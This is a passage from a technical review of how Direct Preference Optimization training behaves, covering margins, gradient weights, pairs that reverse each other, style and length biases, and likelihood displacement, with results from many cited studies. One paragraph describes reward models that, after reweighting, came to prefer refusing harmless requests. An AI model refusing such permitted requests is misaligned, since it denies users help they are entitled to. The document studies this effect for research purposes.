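| 60% | 0.405 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 2.944 | 29.4 | 5.9 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Chen and colleagues express the same result as a ratio of probabilities. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, perfect training multiplies the reference model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). With 80% agreement, the best margin is finite, but reaching it means multiplying the ratio by 16 at β = 0.5 and by about a million at β = 0.1.

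Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) address the last row of the table in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They argue that if every rater prefers the same answer, the Bradley-Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. A larger β normally reduces the best margin, which is the reward difference divided by β, but an infinite difference divided by β is still infinite.

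The restraint weakens well before agreement is complete. Going from 50% to 60% agreement adds 0.405 to the best margin, and so does going from 98% to 98.7%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard this as undesirable, because the objective rewards a tiny increase in agreement near 100% as much as a substantial increase near 50%.

Few real preferences are unanimous, but a dataset with one label per pair makes them all look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one answer, the best margin should be 1.386, but a single label makes it infinite. Worse, a single rater will pick the minority answer one time in five, and the loss then pushes without limit in the wrong direction. Recording three raters' votes would help only partly, since all three would still choose the majority answer 51% of the time. Chen and colleagues also distinguish real unanimity, which justifies an infinite ratio, from a single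 vote, where more votes should be collected.

Other theoretical work from the same year supports this. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that a policy trained on a finite set of recorded pairs overfits however strong the KL penalty is. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) finds that, for a single pair, DPO has no finite optimum and drives the rejected answer's probability towards zero.

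Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect in a toy model with three possible answers and no prompt. The data contained one comparison for each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every value of β they tried. In another test, the probability of an answer that never won a comparison fell to zero at every β. They expect this second problem to be more common in practice, because when a dataset is small and the number of possible answers is huge, many answers will never have had the chance to win.

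Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF may suffer less because its reward model usually underfits. The model gives finite scores even when the labels seem to imply infinite ones, so the KL penalty still has some effect in the next stage. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection. Developers can compensate by stopping training early, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a fixed target of Δ = 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and the loss rises again if a pair's gap exceeds it.

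The infinite margin comes from a toy model with a separate adjustable number for each answer, and it shouldn't be taken as a prediction about real language models, which use the same weights for every pair. In a language model, conflicting labels on similar prompts can partly cancel out, much as several votes on one pair would, at least until the model starts to memorise individual pairs. Training also usually ends long before the margins get very large. Although β alone won't stop the margins from widening, how far they widen depends on the length of the run.

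### Pairs that the reference model gets wrong

The lack of a stopping point matters more because training does not concentrate on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. A pair's gradient weight depends only on how much its gap has changed since training began. At the first step every pair has a weight of 0.5, including those that the reference model already orders correctly by a wide gap.

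In an example with β = 0.1, the reference model favours the chosen answer by 50 nats in one pair and the rejected answer by 50 nats in another. If both pairs gain 25 nats, both weights fall to 0.076. The model now favours the chosen answer by 75 nats in the first pair, but still favours the rejected answer by 25 in the second. The second pair's order flips only when its Δ passes 50 nats, by which point its margin is 5 and its loss has fallen to 0.0067. Under the simplified assumptions used earlier, raising Δ from 25 to 50 nats takes about ten times as much training as raising it from 0 to 25.

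A gap of 50 nats over a 400-token answer is only 0.125 nats per token. Chen and colleagues found that the hard-to-learn pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones, and that the easy ones generally had less ambiguous labels. With β = 0.01, the 50-nat pair would flip at a loss of 0.474, when its weight was still 0.38. But every other pair could also move ten times as far before its weight faded.

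This arithmetic helps explain why DPO had corrected so few misordered pairs in the Pythia run when validation loss was lowest. Chen and colleagues followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs over five passes and found that training mostly increased the margins of pairs that were already in the right order. Margins also rose on pairs that stayed in the wrong order, but not by enough to flip them. Margins fell only on pairs that started in the right order and ended in the wrong one. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss began to rise. The main results also held for GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, with three runs of each model.

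Zephyr 7B ordered 42% of one validation set correctly. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training on the true proportions of rater preferences would raise this to about 99%, the median over a range of β values.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premature satisfaction" for a gradient that weakens before the model ranks a pair correctly. In the paper's example, β is 1, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 3 nats, and training has reduced that gap to 1 nat. The margin relative to the reference is therefore 2, and the gradient weight has fallen to 0.119 although the model still favours the rejected answer. If the weight depended only on the model's current gap, it would be 0.731, about six times as large.

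A better reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues measured three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Even a version already trained with another preference method, SimPO, gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. They didn't adjust for answer length, which may inflate that figure.

Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) changes DPO only when the reference model favours the rejected answer, in which case it treats the reference gap as zero. With the same starting model, data and settings, HyPO raised ranking accuracy from DPO's 55.9% to 60.4%, and an AI judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's in about 56% of comparisons. Combining DPO with ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers raised ranking accuracy only to 56.3%, so extra training on those answers doesn't explain HyPO's gain.

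An improvement of 4.5 points still leaves almost 40% of pairs misordered. But this comparison used β = 0.01, where a 50-nat gain lowers a pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.38, so premature satisfaction was probably mild. It could account for more of the errors at β = 0.1 or 0.5.

Pushing harder on these pairs isn't always good, either. If the reference model disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error. Houliston and colleagues worry about the opposite of premature satisfaction, which is that DPO updates too strongly on mislabelled pairs. They expect these pairs to have low or negative margins, because a good model is hard to fit to wrong labels, and DPO gives large updates to pairs with such margins. They therefore weaken the updates on pairs whose labels seem uncertain, and report that with GPT-2 Medium this performs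 better overall than plain DPO. Whether to strengthen or weaken the updates depends on how many of the disagreements between the reference model and the labels are the raters' mistakes, which can't be determined from a dataset with one vote per pair.

### Current order and change since the start

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) sorts pairs into four cases, by whether the model currently orders them correctly and whether the gap has moved towards the chosen or the rejected answer since the reference model. The made-up numbers below illustrate these cases at β = 0.1, where a positive gap favours the chosen answer.

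| Current order | Since the reference model | Reference gap → current gap (nats) | Margin | Gradient weight | Verdict of Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Gained | +10 → +40 | 3 | 0.047 | Small update, ideal |
| Right | Lost | +40 → +10 | −3 | 0.953 | Large update, overfitting |
| Wrong | Gained | −40 → −10 | 3 | 0.047 | Small update, underfitting |
| Wrong | Lost | −10 → −40 | −3 | 0.953 | Large update, ideal |

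A pair's gradient weight depends on how much its gap has changed from the reference model's, not on whether the pair is now correctly ordered. A misordered pair that has gained 30 nats therefore gets the same small weight as a correctly ordered pair with the same gain, which is another example of premature satisfaction. DPO can produce all four cases because it measures each pair against the reference model's gap.

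"Overfitting" is a debatable name for a large update on a pair that the model still ranks correctly but whose margin has shrunk. Every pair starts at margin 0, so a pair can reach this state only if updates from other pairs have reduced its margin. Restoring some of that margin might keep the ranking from flipping. The gaps that keep widening after they are won mostly belong to correctly ranked pairs whose margins are still growing. These pairs get small updates, which Deng and colleagues consider ideal, but the updates can add up over a long run, especially if most of the dataset is in this state.

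SimPO removes the reference model, which changes which errors occur. It uses the average log-probability per token and sets the same target lead for every pair. Misordered pairs always get a large update, which solves the underfitting problem, but correctly ordered pairs whose lead is below the target also get one. Deng and colleagues propose a loss that adjusts the target for each pair and drops it to zero for pairs with a comfortable lead.

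Some evidence supports keeping the reference model's influence. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Pythia, varying the weight of the reference gap in the loss from zero to twice its usual value. Ranking accuracy and win rate tended to move together when the reference gap had more weight. Correcting more pairs is less useful if the model's own answers get worse in the process.

### Easy and hard pairs during training

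In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured how groups of preference pairs progress during training. They worked with models that answer questions about images, where the chosen answer describes the image faithfully and the rejected one contains invented details. They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 90% of a preference dataset and split the other 10%, kept for validation, into four equal groups from easiest to hardest.

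The pairs had no difficulty labels, so their difficulty was estimated in three ways. In the first, a pair was easy if CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, scored the chosen answer far higher than the rejected one. The second used the gap in log-probability between the two answers under LLaVA-v1.5-7B before preference training. The third combined the first two measures.

On all three measures, the harder groups had lower rewards than the easier ones throughout training. Qiu and colleagues also summed the reward difference between the easiest and hardest groups over the whole run and found a persistent advantage for the easy pairs. Three runs with different random seeds gave very similar results.

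The log-probability measure is especially informative because it comes from the same model that was then trained. Its easiest group contains the pairs on which the model already had the largest lead, and these pairs gained the most during training. Their higher rewards don't simply reflect that initial lead, because DPO's reward counts only change from the reference model.

In these measurements, hard pairs improve less than easy ones. Qiu and colleagues describe a limited capacity to fit hard pairs but report no decline in the reward for those pairs. A hard pair also need not be an opposed pair. It may call for the same behaviour as an easy one and differ only in how subtle the invented detail is.

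The loss gives every pair the same weight at the start, so the faster progress on easy pairs must come from their content. One likely reason is that obvious errors resemble each other, so an update on one easy pair also helps with many others, while a subtle error needs a more specific correction.

Difficulty-aware DPO (DA-DPO) tries to slow down the easy pairs by multiplying β by a number between 1 and 2, which is larger for easier pairs. The paper uses a base β of 0.2, so the effective β ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving less weight to easy pairs, but β also multiplies the whole gradient, so at the first step the easiest pairs get up to twice the weight of the hardest. The order reverses once both margins have grown by about 4.4 nats, and by 20 nats the hardest pairs get roughly 27 times the weight of the easiest. The method therefore mainly limits how far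 easy pairs go, and doesn't slow them at the start.

This reduced the reward gap between easy and hard pairs, and the trained models also did better on other tests. All figures are percentages for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

| Training | Image descriptions with invented content (AMBER) | Visual reasoning accuracy (GQA) | General image understanding (SeedBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
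| DPO | 35.7 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

Ordinary DPO barely reduced invented content on this benchmark and lowered the model's visual reasoning score by 16.7 points. DA-DPO avoided most of that drop. But it also raises the effective β for nearly every pair, so some of the benefit could come from training more cautiously overall. Running ordinary DPO with β between 0.2 and 0.4 would help show how much.

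Deleting easy pairs worked less well. When Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the data, visual reasoning recovered to 53–56%, but general image understanding fell to 50–52%, below ordinary DPO. The model evidently still learns something useful from easy pairs.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a separate model on each quarter of the data, ranked by difficulty. Before training, 54.7% of answers on another benchmark, Object HalBench, mentioned objects that weren't in the image. With difficulty estimated by CLIP, training on the easiest quarter reduced this to 52.7%, and training on the hardest quarter reduced it to 41.3%. With difficulty estimated from LLaVA's own probabilities, the pattern was much weaker, and the second-hardest quarter did best, at 42.3%. They blame noise in the hardest quarter, where some of the "rejected" answers were correct.

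## How a gain on some pairs reverses the order of others

The model scores all preference pairs with the same weights, so an update that widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in one pair also changes the gaps in other pairs. It may widen those gaps or narrow them, and enough narrowing reverses the order of pairs that the model used to rank correctly.

### Two features shared by opposed pairs

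In disputes about facts, like those in the persuasion experiments, the chosen answer holds firm when the other side is wrong (type A pairs) and gives way when the other side is right (type B pairs). This example assumes that only two features of an answer matter: a general disposition to hold firm, and sensitivity to context, meaning how well the answer suits the argument it replies to. Subtracting the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's gives a feature difference of (2, 1) for type A and (−2, 1) for type B. The two types call for opposite dispositions, but in both the chosen answer suits the context better.

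The model has one adjustable weight per feature. When the weights change, a pair's gap changes by

(change in weight 1 × feature difference 1) + (change in weight 2 × feature difference 2)

A training step on an A pair moves the weights in the direction of that pair's feature difference, so one unit of training on A raises the first weight by 2 and the second by 1. This adds 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 nats to every A gap and changes every B gap by −2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −3 nats. After u units, the A gaps have gained 5u nats and the B gaps have lost 3u. If a B pair starts with a gap of 1.5 nats in favour of the right answer, the gap reaches zero at u = 0.5, and with further training the model ranks the wrong answer higher.

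The table follows one A pair and one B pair while the model trains on A alone with β = 0.1.

| Training on A (u) | Gain in A's gap (nats) | A's margin | A's gradient weight | B's gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 0.12 | −10.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | −28.5 |

A's gradient weight has barely fallen when the B pair flips, so the gradient shrinks much too late to prevent the flip. With β = 0.5, the B pair still flips when A has gained 2.5 nats, but A reaches a margin of 2 after gaining only 4 nats. At that point the B pair is wrong by 0.9 nats instead of 10.5.

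Of the 5 nats that A gains per unit, 4 come from the general disposition and only 1 from sensitivity to context. If the context feature were stronger, with differences of (2, 3) and (−2, 3), each unit of training on A would add 13 nats to A and 5 to B, so training on one side would help both. This may explain the two Llama runs that did not follow the pattern in the value-conflict experiments.

In a real network, the gradients of the two gaps take the place of the feature differences. If those gradients point in broadly opposite directions, a small step that widens one gap narrows the other. The gradients change during training, so the constant 5-to-3 trade-off holds only in the example.

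### Adding some pairs of the other type

Now suppose 90% of the training pairs are type A, 10% are type B, and β = 1, so each pair's margin equals the change in its gap. The initial gradient weight is 0.5, so B's margin changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.9 × −3 + 0.1 × 5) = −1.1, while A's grows at 2.1. B gets worse at first, even though the training data includes B pairs.

The reversal is temporary. A's weight shrinks as its margin grows, and B's weight rises as its margin falls. B's margin stops falling once a B pair has 5.4 times the weight of an A pair. In a numerical calculation of the steps, B's margin reaches its lowest point at about −0.71, when A's is close to 2, and returns to zero after roughly four times as much training. From then on, both margins are positive and growing. This is possible because one setting of the model's weights orders both types correctly, since raising the second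 weight alone increases every margin.

The low point of −0.71 is a margin, so its size in nats depends on β. At β = 0.5 it is a fall of about 1.4 nats, and the B pair that started with the preferred response 1.5 nats ahead just keeps its order. At β = 0.1 the fall is about 7 nats, and the pair is in the wrong order for part of the run. Someone who checked the B pairs early in such a run would see damage that looks like overtraining, but stopping then would preserve the damage, which further training would undo.

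With these feature differences, B falls at the start only if A makes up more than 62.5% of the data. This threshold depends on how strong the shared disposition is, and with differences of (5, 1) and (−5, 1) it is 52%.

The harm to B lasts only if something stops B from recovering. The simplest case is one-sided data, which has no B pairs to counteract the training on A. Mixed data can have the same effect if the model has no feature that separates the two contexts. With feature differences of (2, 0) for A and (−2, 0) for B, every gain for A is an equal loss for B. The 90/10 mix then settles at a margin of log 9 ≈ 2.2 for A and −2.2 for B, the same result as if 90% of raters had preferred one response and 10% the other. At β = 0.1, every B gap ends up 22 nats worse.

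Features that don't generalise can also cause lasting harm. The model may fix the B pairs in its training data by memorising details of those prompts. Their margins recover, but new B prompts lack those details, so the model still applies its stronger disposition to hold firm. The training log would then show a recovery that doesn't extend to users' prompts.

### Which preferences the model learns first

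The same arithmetic appears in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024), which studied what happens when DPO teaches several behaviours at once. The study used a collection of persona statements from Anthropic, with 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that don't. The model had to say whether it would make each statement, so the chosen answer was "Yes" for one half and "No" for the other.

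For each behaviour, Im and Li took the model's internal representations of the statements and subtracted the average for the "No" half from the average for the "Yes" half. The longer the resulting vector, the more distinguishable the behaviour. They proved an upper limit on how fast the output layer's weights can change, and this limit rises in proportion to distinguishability. When they trained only that layer of Llama-2-7B, the weights changed faster and the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable behaviours.

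When several behaviours are trained in the same run, the first update points along the average of their differences. Its effect on each behaviour is proportional to the dot product of that average with the behaviour's own difference. Im and Li call a rescaled version of this dot product the priority level. In the 90/10 example, the weighted average is (1.6, 1), and its dot products with A and B are 4.2 and −2.2. Multiplying these by the initial gradient weight of 1/2 gives the starting rates of 2.1 and −1.1. So a behaviour's priority depends on how clear it is, how common it is, and whether the other behaviours in the data point the same way.

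Im and Li then trained a model on two personas at a time. The model learned the higher-priority behaviour faster, and the loss curves were further apart when the difference in priority was larger. This also held when they trained all of the model's weights, and with Mistral-7B. The experiments confirm the order of learning but don't show a reversal, because the curves measure the speed of learning and the personas weren't opposed pairs.

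Models also learn clear preferences faster in ordinary chat data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. In the group with the largest differences, the loss fell faster, and reward accuracy and margins ended higher. Each group had its own training run, so competition between groups can't explain the result. About half the pairs in the full dataset have a rating difference below 1, so slowly learned pairs are common.

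A model may quickly lose preferences that it learned quickly. DPO moved the representations of the "Yes" and "No" statements further apart, which made the behaviours easier to distinguish. When Im and Li then swapped the labels and trained again, the loss fell faster when they started from the DPO-trained model than from the original one. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, the first steps of this retraining reversed most of the earlier training. A developer who follows one kind of preference training with its opposite should therefore expect the second stage to take effect sooner than the first did.

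### When the model can't satisfy every preference

In the case with no context feature, training favoured the majority because no setting of the weights could satisfy both types. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves a general version of this. The standard derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any assignment of probabilities to answers. A real model has too few parameters to do this, so DPO is a misspecified estimator, meaning that the true rewards lie outside the set the model can express.

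DPO then finds the rewards in that set that minimise the total KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each comparison weighted by the number of pairs in which it appears. If the model can express the true rewards, these counts don't affect the result. Otherwise, they determine which preferences the model satisfies at the expense of others.

The paper's example has one prompt and three answers with true rewards of 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The model has a single parameter, θ, and starts by giving each answer a probability of one third. The probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ) for the best answer, e^θ for the middle and 1 for the worst. Raising θ makes the middle answer more likely and the best one less likely, and no change to θ can make both more likely.

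Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the middle answer with the worst. The middle answer is the better of the two, so DPO raises θ. This improves the order of those pairs but reverses the order of the rest. The table shows the results for β = 1 when one kind of comparison makes up almost all of the data.

| Main comparison in the data | θ | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
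|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| Middle against worst | 1 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| Best against middle | −0.5 | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
| Best against worst | −2 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 2.75 |

The counts needn't be this extreme. If the other two comparisons are equally common, the best answer no longer ranks first once middle-against-worst pairs make up about 65% of the data. With equal numbers of all three, θ settles at about −0.43 and the best answer ranks first.

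The example assumes a perfect optimiser and unlimited pairs labelled according to the true rewards, so the failure can't come from bad labels, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions wouldn't fix it. Gopalan and colleagues also show that two-stage RLHF, given an accurate reward model, would have raised the same one-parameter model's average reward. In the failing case, the reward drops from the first step, so the cause is the data mix and the model's capacity, and no checkpoint during training would have beaten the starting point.

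How much this matters for large models is less clear. A model with billions of parameters can probably order all of its tens of thousands of training pairs correctly. But the limit applies to all possible prompts and answers, where the model has to generalise. In the paper's tests, DPO raised accuracy over the starting model in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B trained on UltraFeedback, which scored 8.16% lower, relative to its starting score, on the separate benchmark RewardBench 2. Two variants of DPO did about as badly in that comparison.

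An average score can rise while scores on some subjects fall. After DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B's overall score on MMLU-Pro rose from 25.37% to 27.06%. But of the ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list, five improved and five declined. Engineering rose from 10.22% to 17.75%, while history fell from 38.06% to 32.55% and law from 27.25% to 23.61%. Several of the subjects that improved had started near 10%, the score expected from guessing on questions with ten options.

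Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, give a clearer case with one-sided data. They ran DPO with the same settings on five public datasets, one of which contains only programming pairs. The table shows, in percentages, how training on that dataset affected two models that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen-2.5-7B before | Qwen-2.5-7B after |
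|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.93 | 70.68 | 72.66 | 84.54 |
| ARC-C (science reasoning) | 54.95 | 45.05 | 59.22 | 59.56 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 60.41 | 53.38 | 60.85 | 61.22 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 76.40 | 69.93 | 73.17 | 70.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.84 | 56.15 | 51.64 | 52.10 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.09 | 50.16 | 56.55 | 58.11 |

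Llama gained almost 13 points on programming but lost 10 on science reasoning, and its average hardly moved. Training the same model with DPO on a broad mixture of pairs raised its ARC-C score to 57.93%, so DPO itself didn't cause the loss. Programming and science questions aren't opposed pairs, but the updates changed weights that other skills depended on. Qwen made a similar gain in programming with little loss elsewhere, so the damage to other skills depends heavily on the model.

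### Length and style as shared features

Length is a good candidate for a feature that many pairs share. According to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the longer answer is chosen 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets. That majority is modest, but length is easy to detect and present in every pair. In the two-feature example, a strong shared feature needs only a slight majority before training starts to move the model towards the rejected answer in the minority pairs.

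*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests style separately from substance. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and one with a subtle error. It then wrote each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat section, the short answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones several hundred. The test compares every correct version with every incorrect version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

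In the three easy comparisons, the better answer has the richer style. In the three normal ones the styles match, and in the three hard ones the worse answer has the richer style. If style is the first feature and correctness the second, the differences between the better and worse answers are values such as (2, 1) for easy pairs, (0, 1) for normal pairs and (−2, 1) for hard pairs. Easy and hard pairs are therefore opposed pairs in style.

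Deng and colleagues ran this test on models trained with DPO and with SimPO, which has no reference model. Before this training, "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning, while "Instruct" models were already finished chat models. The figures are the percentage of pairs in the right order.

| Model | Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | DPO | 89.8 | 58.7 | 18.7 |
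| | SimPO | 86.3 | 58.7 | 23.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Base | DPO | 91.6 | 57.4 | 15.0 |
| | SimPO | 87.5 | 60.2 | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 91.3 | 55.5 | 12.9 |
| | SimPO | 89.0 | 57.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 89.6 | 55.4 | 15.1 |
| | SimPO | 86.1 | 58.7 | 22.4 |

On Mistral-7B-Base, DPO scores 89.8% on easy pairs, where style favours the better answer, and 18.7% on hard pairs, where style favours the worse one. Style therefore outweighs correctness in most of the hard pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on every type of pair. SimPO scores 3.5 points lower than DPO on the easy pairs, 4.8 points higher on the hard ones, and the same when the styles match. It seems to rely on style a little less without being any better at judging correctness.

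These results show a gap between easy and hard pairs, but they don't show that preference training lowered the hard score, because Deng and colleagues' table doesn't include the models before that training. Dedicated reward models have the same weakness in a milder form. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best overall of those Liu and colleagues tested, scored 89.0% on easy pairs and 46.6% on hard ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored lower on easy pairs (57.5%) than on hard ones (69.4%), so a preference for rich style isn't inevitable.

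The scoring method makes the missing baseline harder to guess. Liu and colleagues scored four DPO models twice, and average accuracy was 6 to 14 points higher with probabilities measured relative to the reference model than with the trained model's probabilities alone. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the trained model's probabilities. But an unadjusted total of log-probabilities would usually favour the shorter answer and produce the opposite split, so their scores probably include some adjustment. If they adjusted by comparing with the reference model, a score of 18.7% on the hard pairs would mean that training had moved about four in five of them towards the wrong answer, whether or not their order flipped.

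On AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended prompts, DPO made Mistral-7B-Base's answers 62% longer than before preference training and Llama3-8B-Base's 46% longer. The Instruct models' answer lengths changed much less (8% longer for Mistral and 2% shorter for Llama), perhaps because their answers were already almost twice as long as the Base models' before DPO.

Deng and colleagues also linked longer answers to pushing further on pairs that the model already orders correctly. When they removed the rule from their method that gives such pairs a target lead of zero, Llama3-8B-Base's answers grew by about 20%, and its length-corrected win rate fell from 26.4% to 22.3%. They suggest that the model was learning to write longer answers from pairs it had already learned, since the chosen answer tends to be longer. But on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the same change increased length by only 3% and raised the win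 rate.

The best before-and-after measurements come from reward models, which train on the same Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues trained one from Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 pairs. They then estimated how each pair affected the RM-Bench results by sampling many slight variations of the trained model's weights and checking whether the loss on that pair rose and fell with the loss on each group of RM-Bench comparisons. Using these estimates, they reweighted the pairs, aiming to worsen results on easy comparisons and improve them on hard ones, and retrained the model from scratch.

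| RM-Bench accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| All subjects, new weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Chat, original weights | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Chat, new weights | 65.5 | 74.3 | 65.9 |
| Harmless requests, original weights | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Harmless requests, new weights | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 |

Averaged over five runs, the hard score rose by 14.2 points and the easy score fell by 14.0, while the normal score barely changed. The two-feature example predicts close to this result if training changes only the weight on style and not the weight on correctness. In chat, the easy and hard scores both ended at about 66%, as if style no longer counted. On programming, the new weights made almost no difference.

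The less obvious damage was in the last two rows, which come from prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, where the better answer helps and the worse one refuses. Refusals are usually short, so a model that has learned to penalise length also learns to favour refusing. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred answer is at least twice as long as a short refusal. The new weights averaged 0.27 on these pairs, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. About a quarter of the pairs had negative weights, which in this method means training with the labels swapped. Setting all 2,112 weights back to 1 shrank the easy-score loss on harmless requests from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on hard pairs.

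A more detailed target, with separate aims for each subject, almost eliminated the loss on easy harmless requests (1.7 points) and still raised the overall hard score by 10.2. But it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The RewardBench 2 figures are the more independent check because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the results, though they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

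## Why the preferred answer itself can become less likely

Training on some preference pairs can reverse the order of others. It can also lower the probability of the chosen answers in its own training pairs, even while those pairs stay in the right order. This second effect is called likelihood displacement, and it has different causes from a reversal.

### How both answers can fall

Suppose a prompt has one-word answers. The reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 60%, the rejected answer 30%, and all other answers 10% combined. The table shows one possible result of DPO.

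| Answer | Before | After | Change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 60% | 30% | −0.69 |
| Rejected | 30% | 0.5% | −4.09 |
| All others | 10% | 69.5% | +1.94 |

The rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 3.4 nats more than the chosen answer's, so Δ is 3.4. At β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.538. The pair counts as a success under both reward accuracy and ranking accuracy, yet more than two-thirds of the time the model now gives an answer that is neither the chosen nor the rejected one.

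The DPO loss doesn't depend on where the lost probability goes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that any model that minimises the loss still does so if we shrink the probabilities of all the stored answers to a prompt by the same factor and move the freed probability to any other answers.

An answer's log-probability can also fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. A chosen answer that starts at 60% can therefore gain at most 0.51 nats. A margin of 2 at β = 0.1 requires the gap between the chosen and rejected answers to widen by 20 nats, so nearly all of that would have to come from the rejected answer becoming less likely. Long answers have more room to rise, since even a good one may have a log-probability of −200 nats. Any single long answer also holds a negligible share of the total probability,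 so a drop in its probability matters mainly as a sign that similar answers are becoming less likely too.

### Coupled gradients

In the previous section, the dot product of two pairs' gradients determined whether a step on one pair helped or hurt the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to the two answers within a pair. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g⁻ that of the rejected answer's. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

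chosen: C · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

rejected: C · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where C is the step size times β times the pair's gradient weight. The made-up numbers below show the three possible outcomes, with changes in units of C.

| ‖g⁺‖² | ‖g⁻‖² | g⁺·g⁻ | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The gap grows in every row, but the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever the dot product is larger than the chosen answer's squared gradient, because the push against the rejected answer then outweighs the push in favour of the chosen one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. They often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, so the more likely failure is that both answers fall together. The last row shows a different problem, which is worse for safety training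 because the answer developers want to suppress becomes more likely.

Shared wording between the chosen and rejected answers makes the dot product larger. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. When the answers were single words ("Positive" or "Negative"), the chosen answer's probability rose. When both answers continued with "sentiment", that probability fell, and when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", it fell further.

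In a simplified model of training where the two answers differ by one token, that token becomes more likely in the chosen answer, the identical tokens after it become less likely, and the probabilities of the tokens before it don't change. The probability of the whole answer can therefore fall even though the language model has become more likely to choose the right label.

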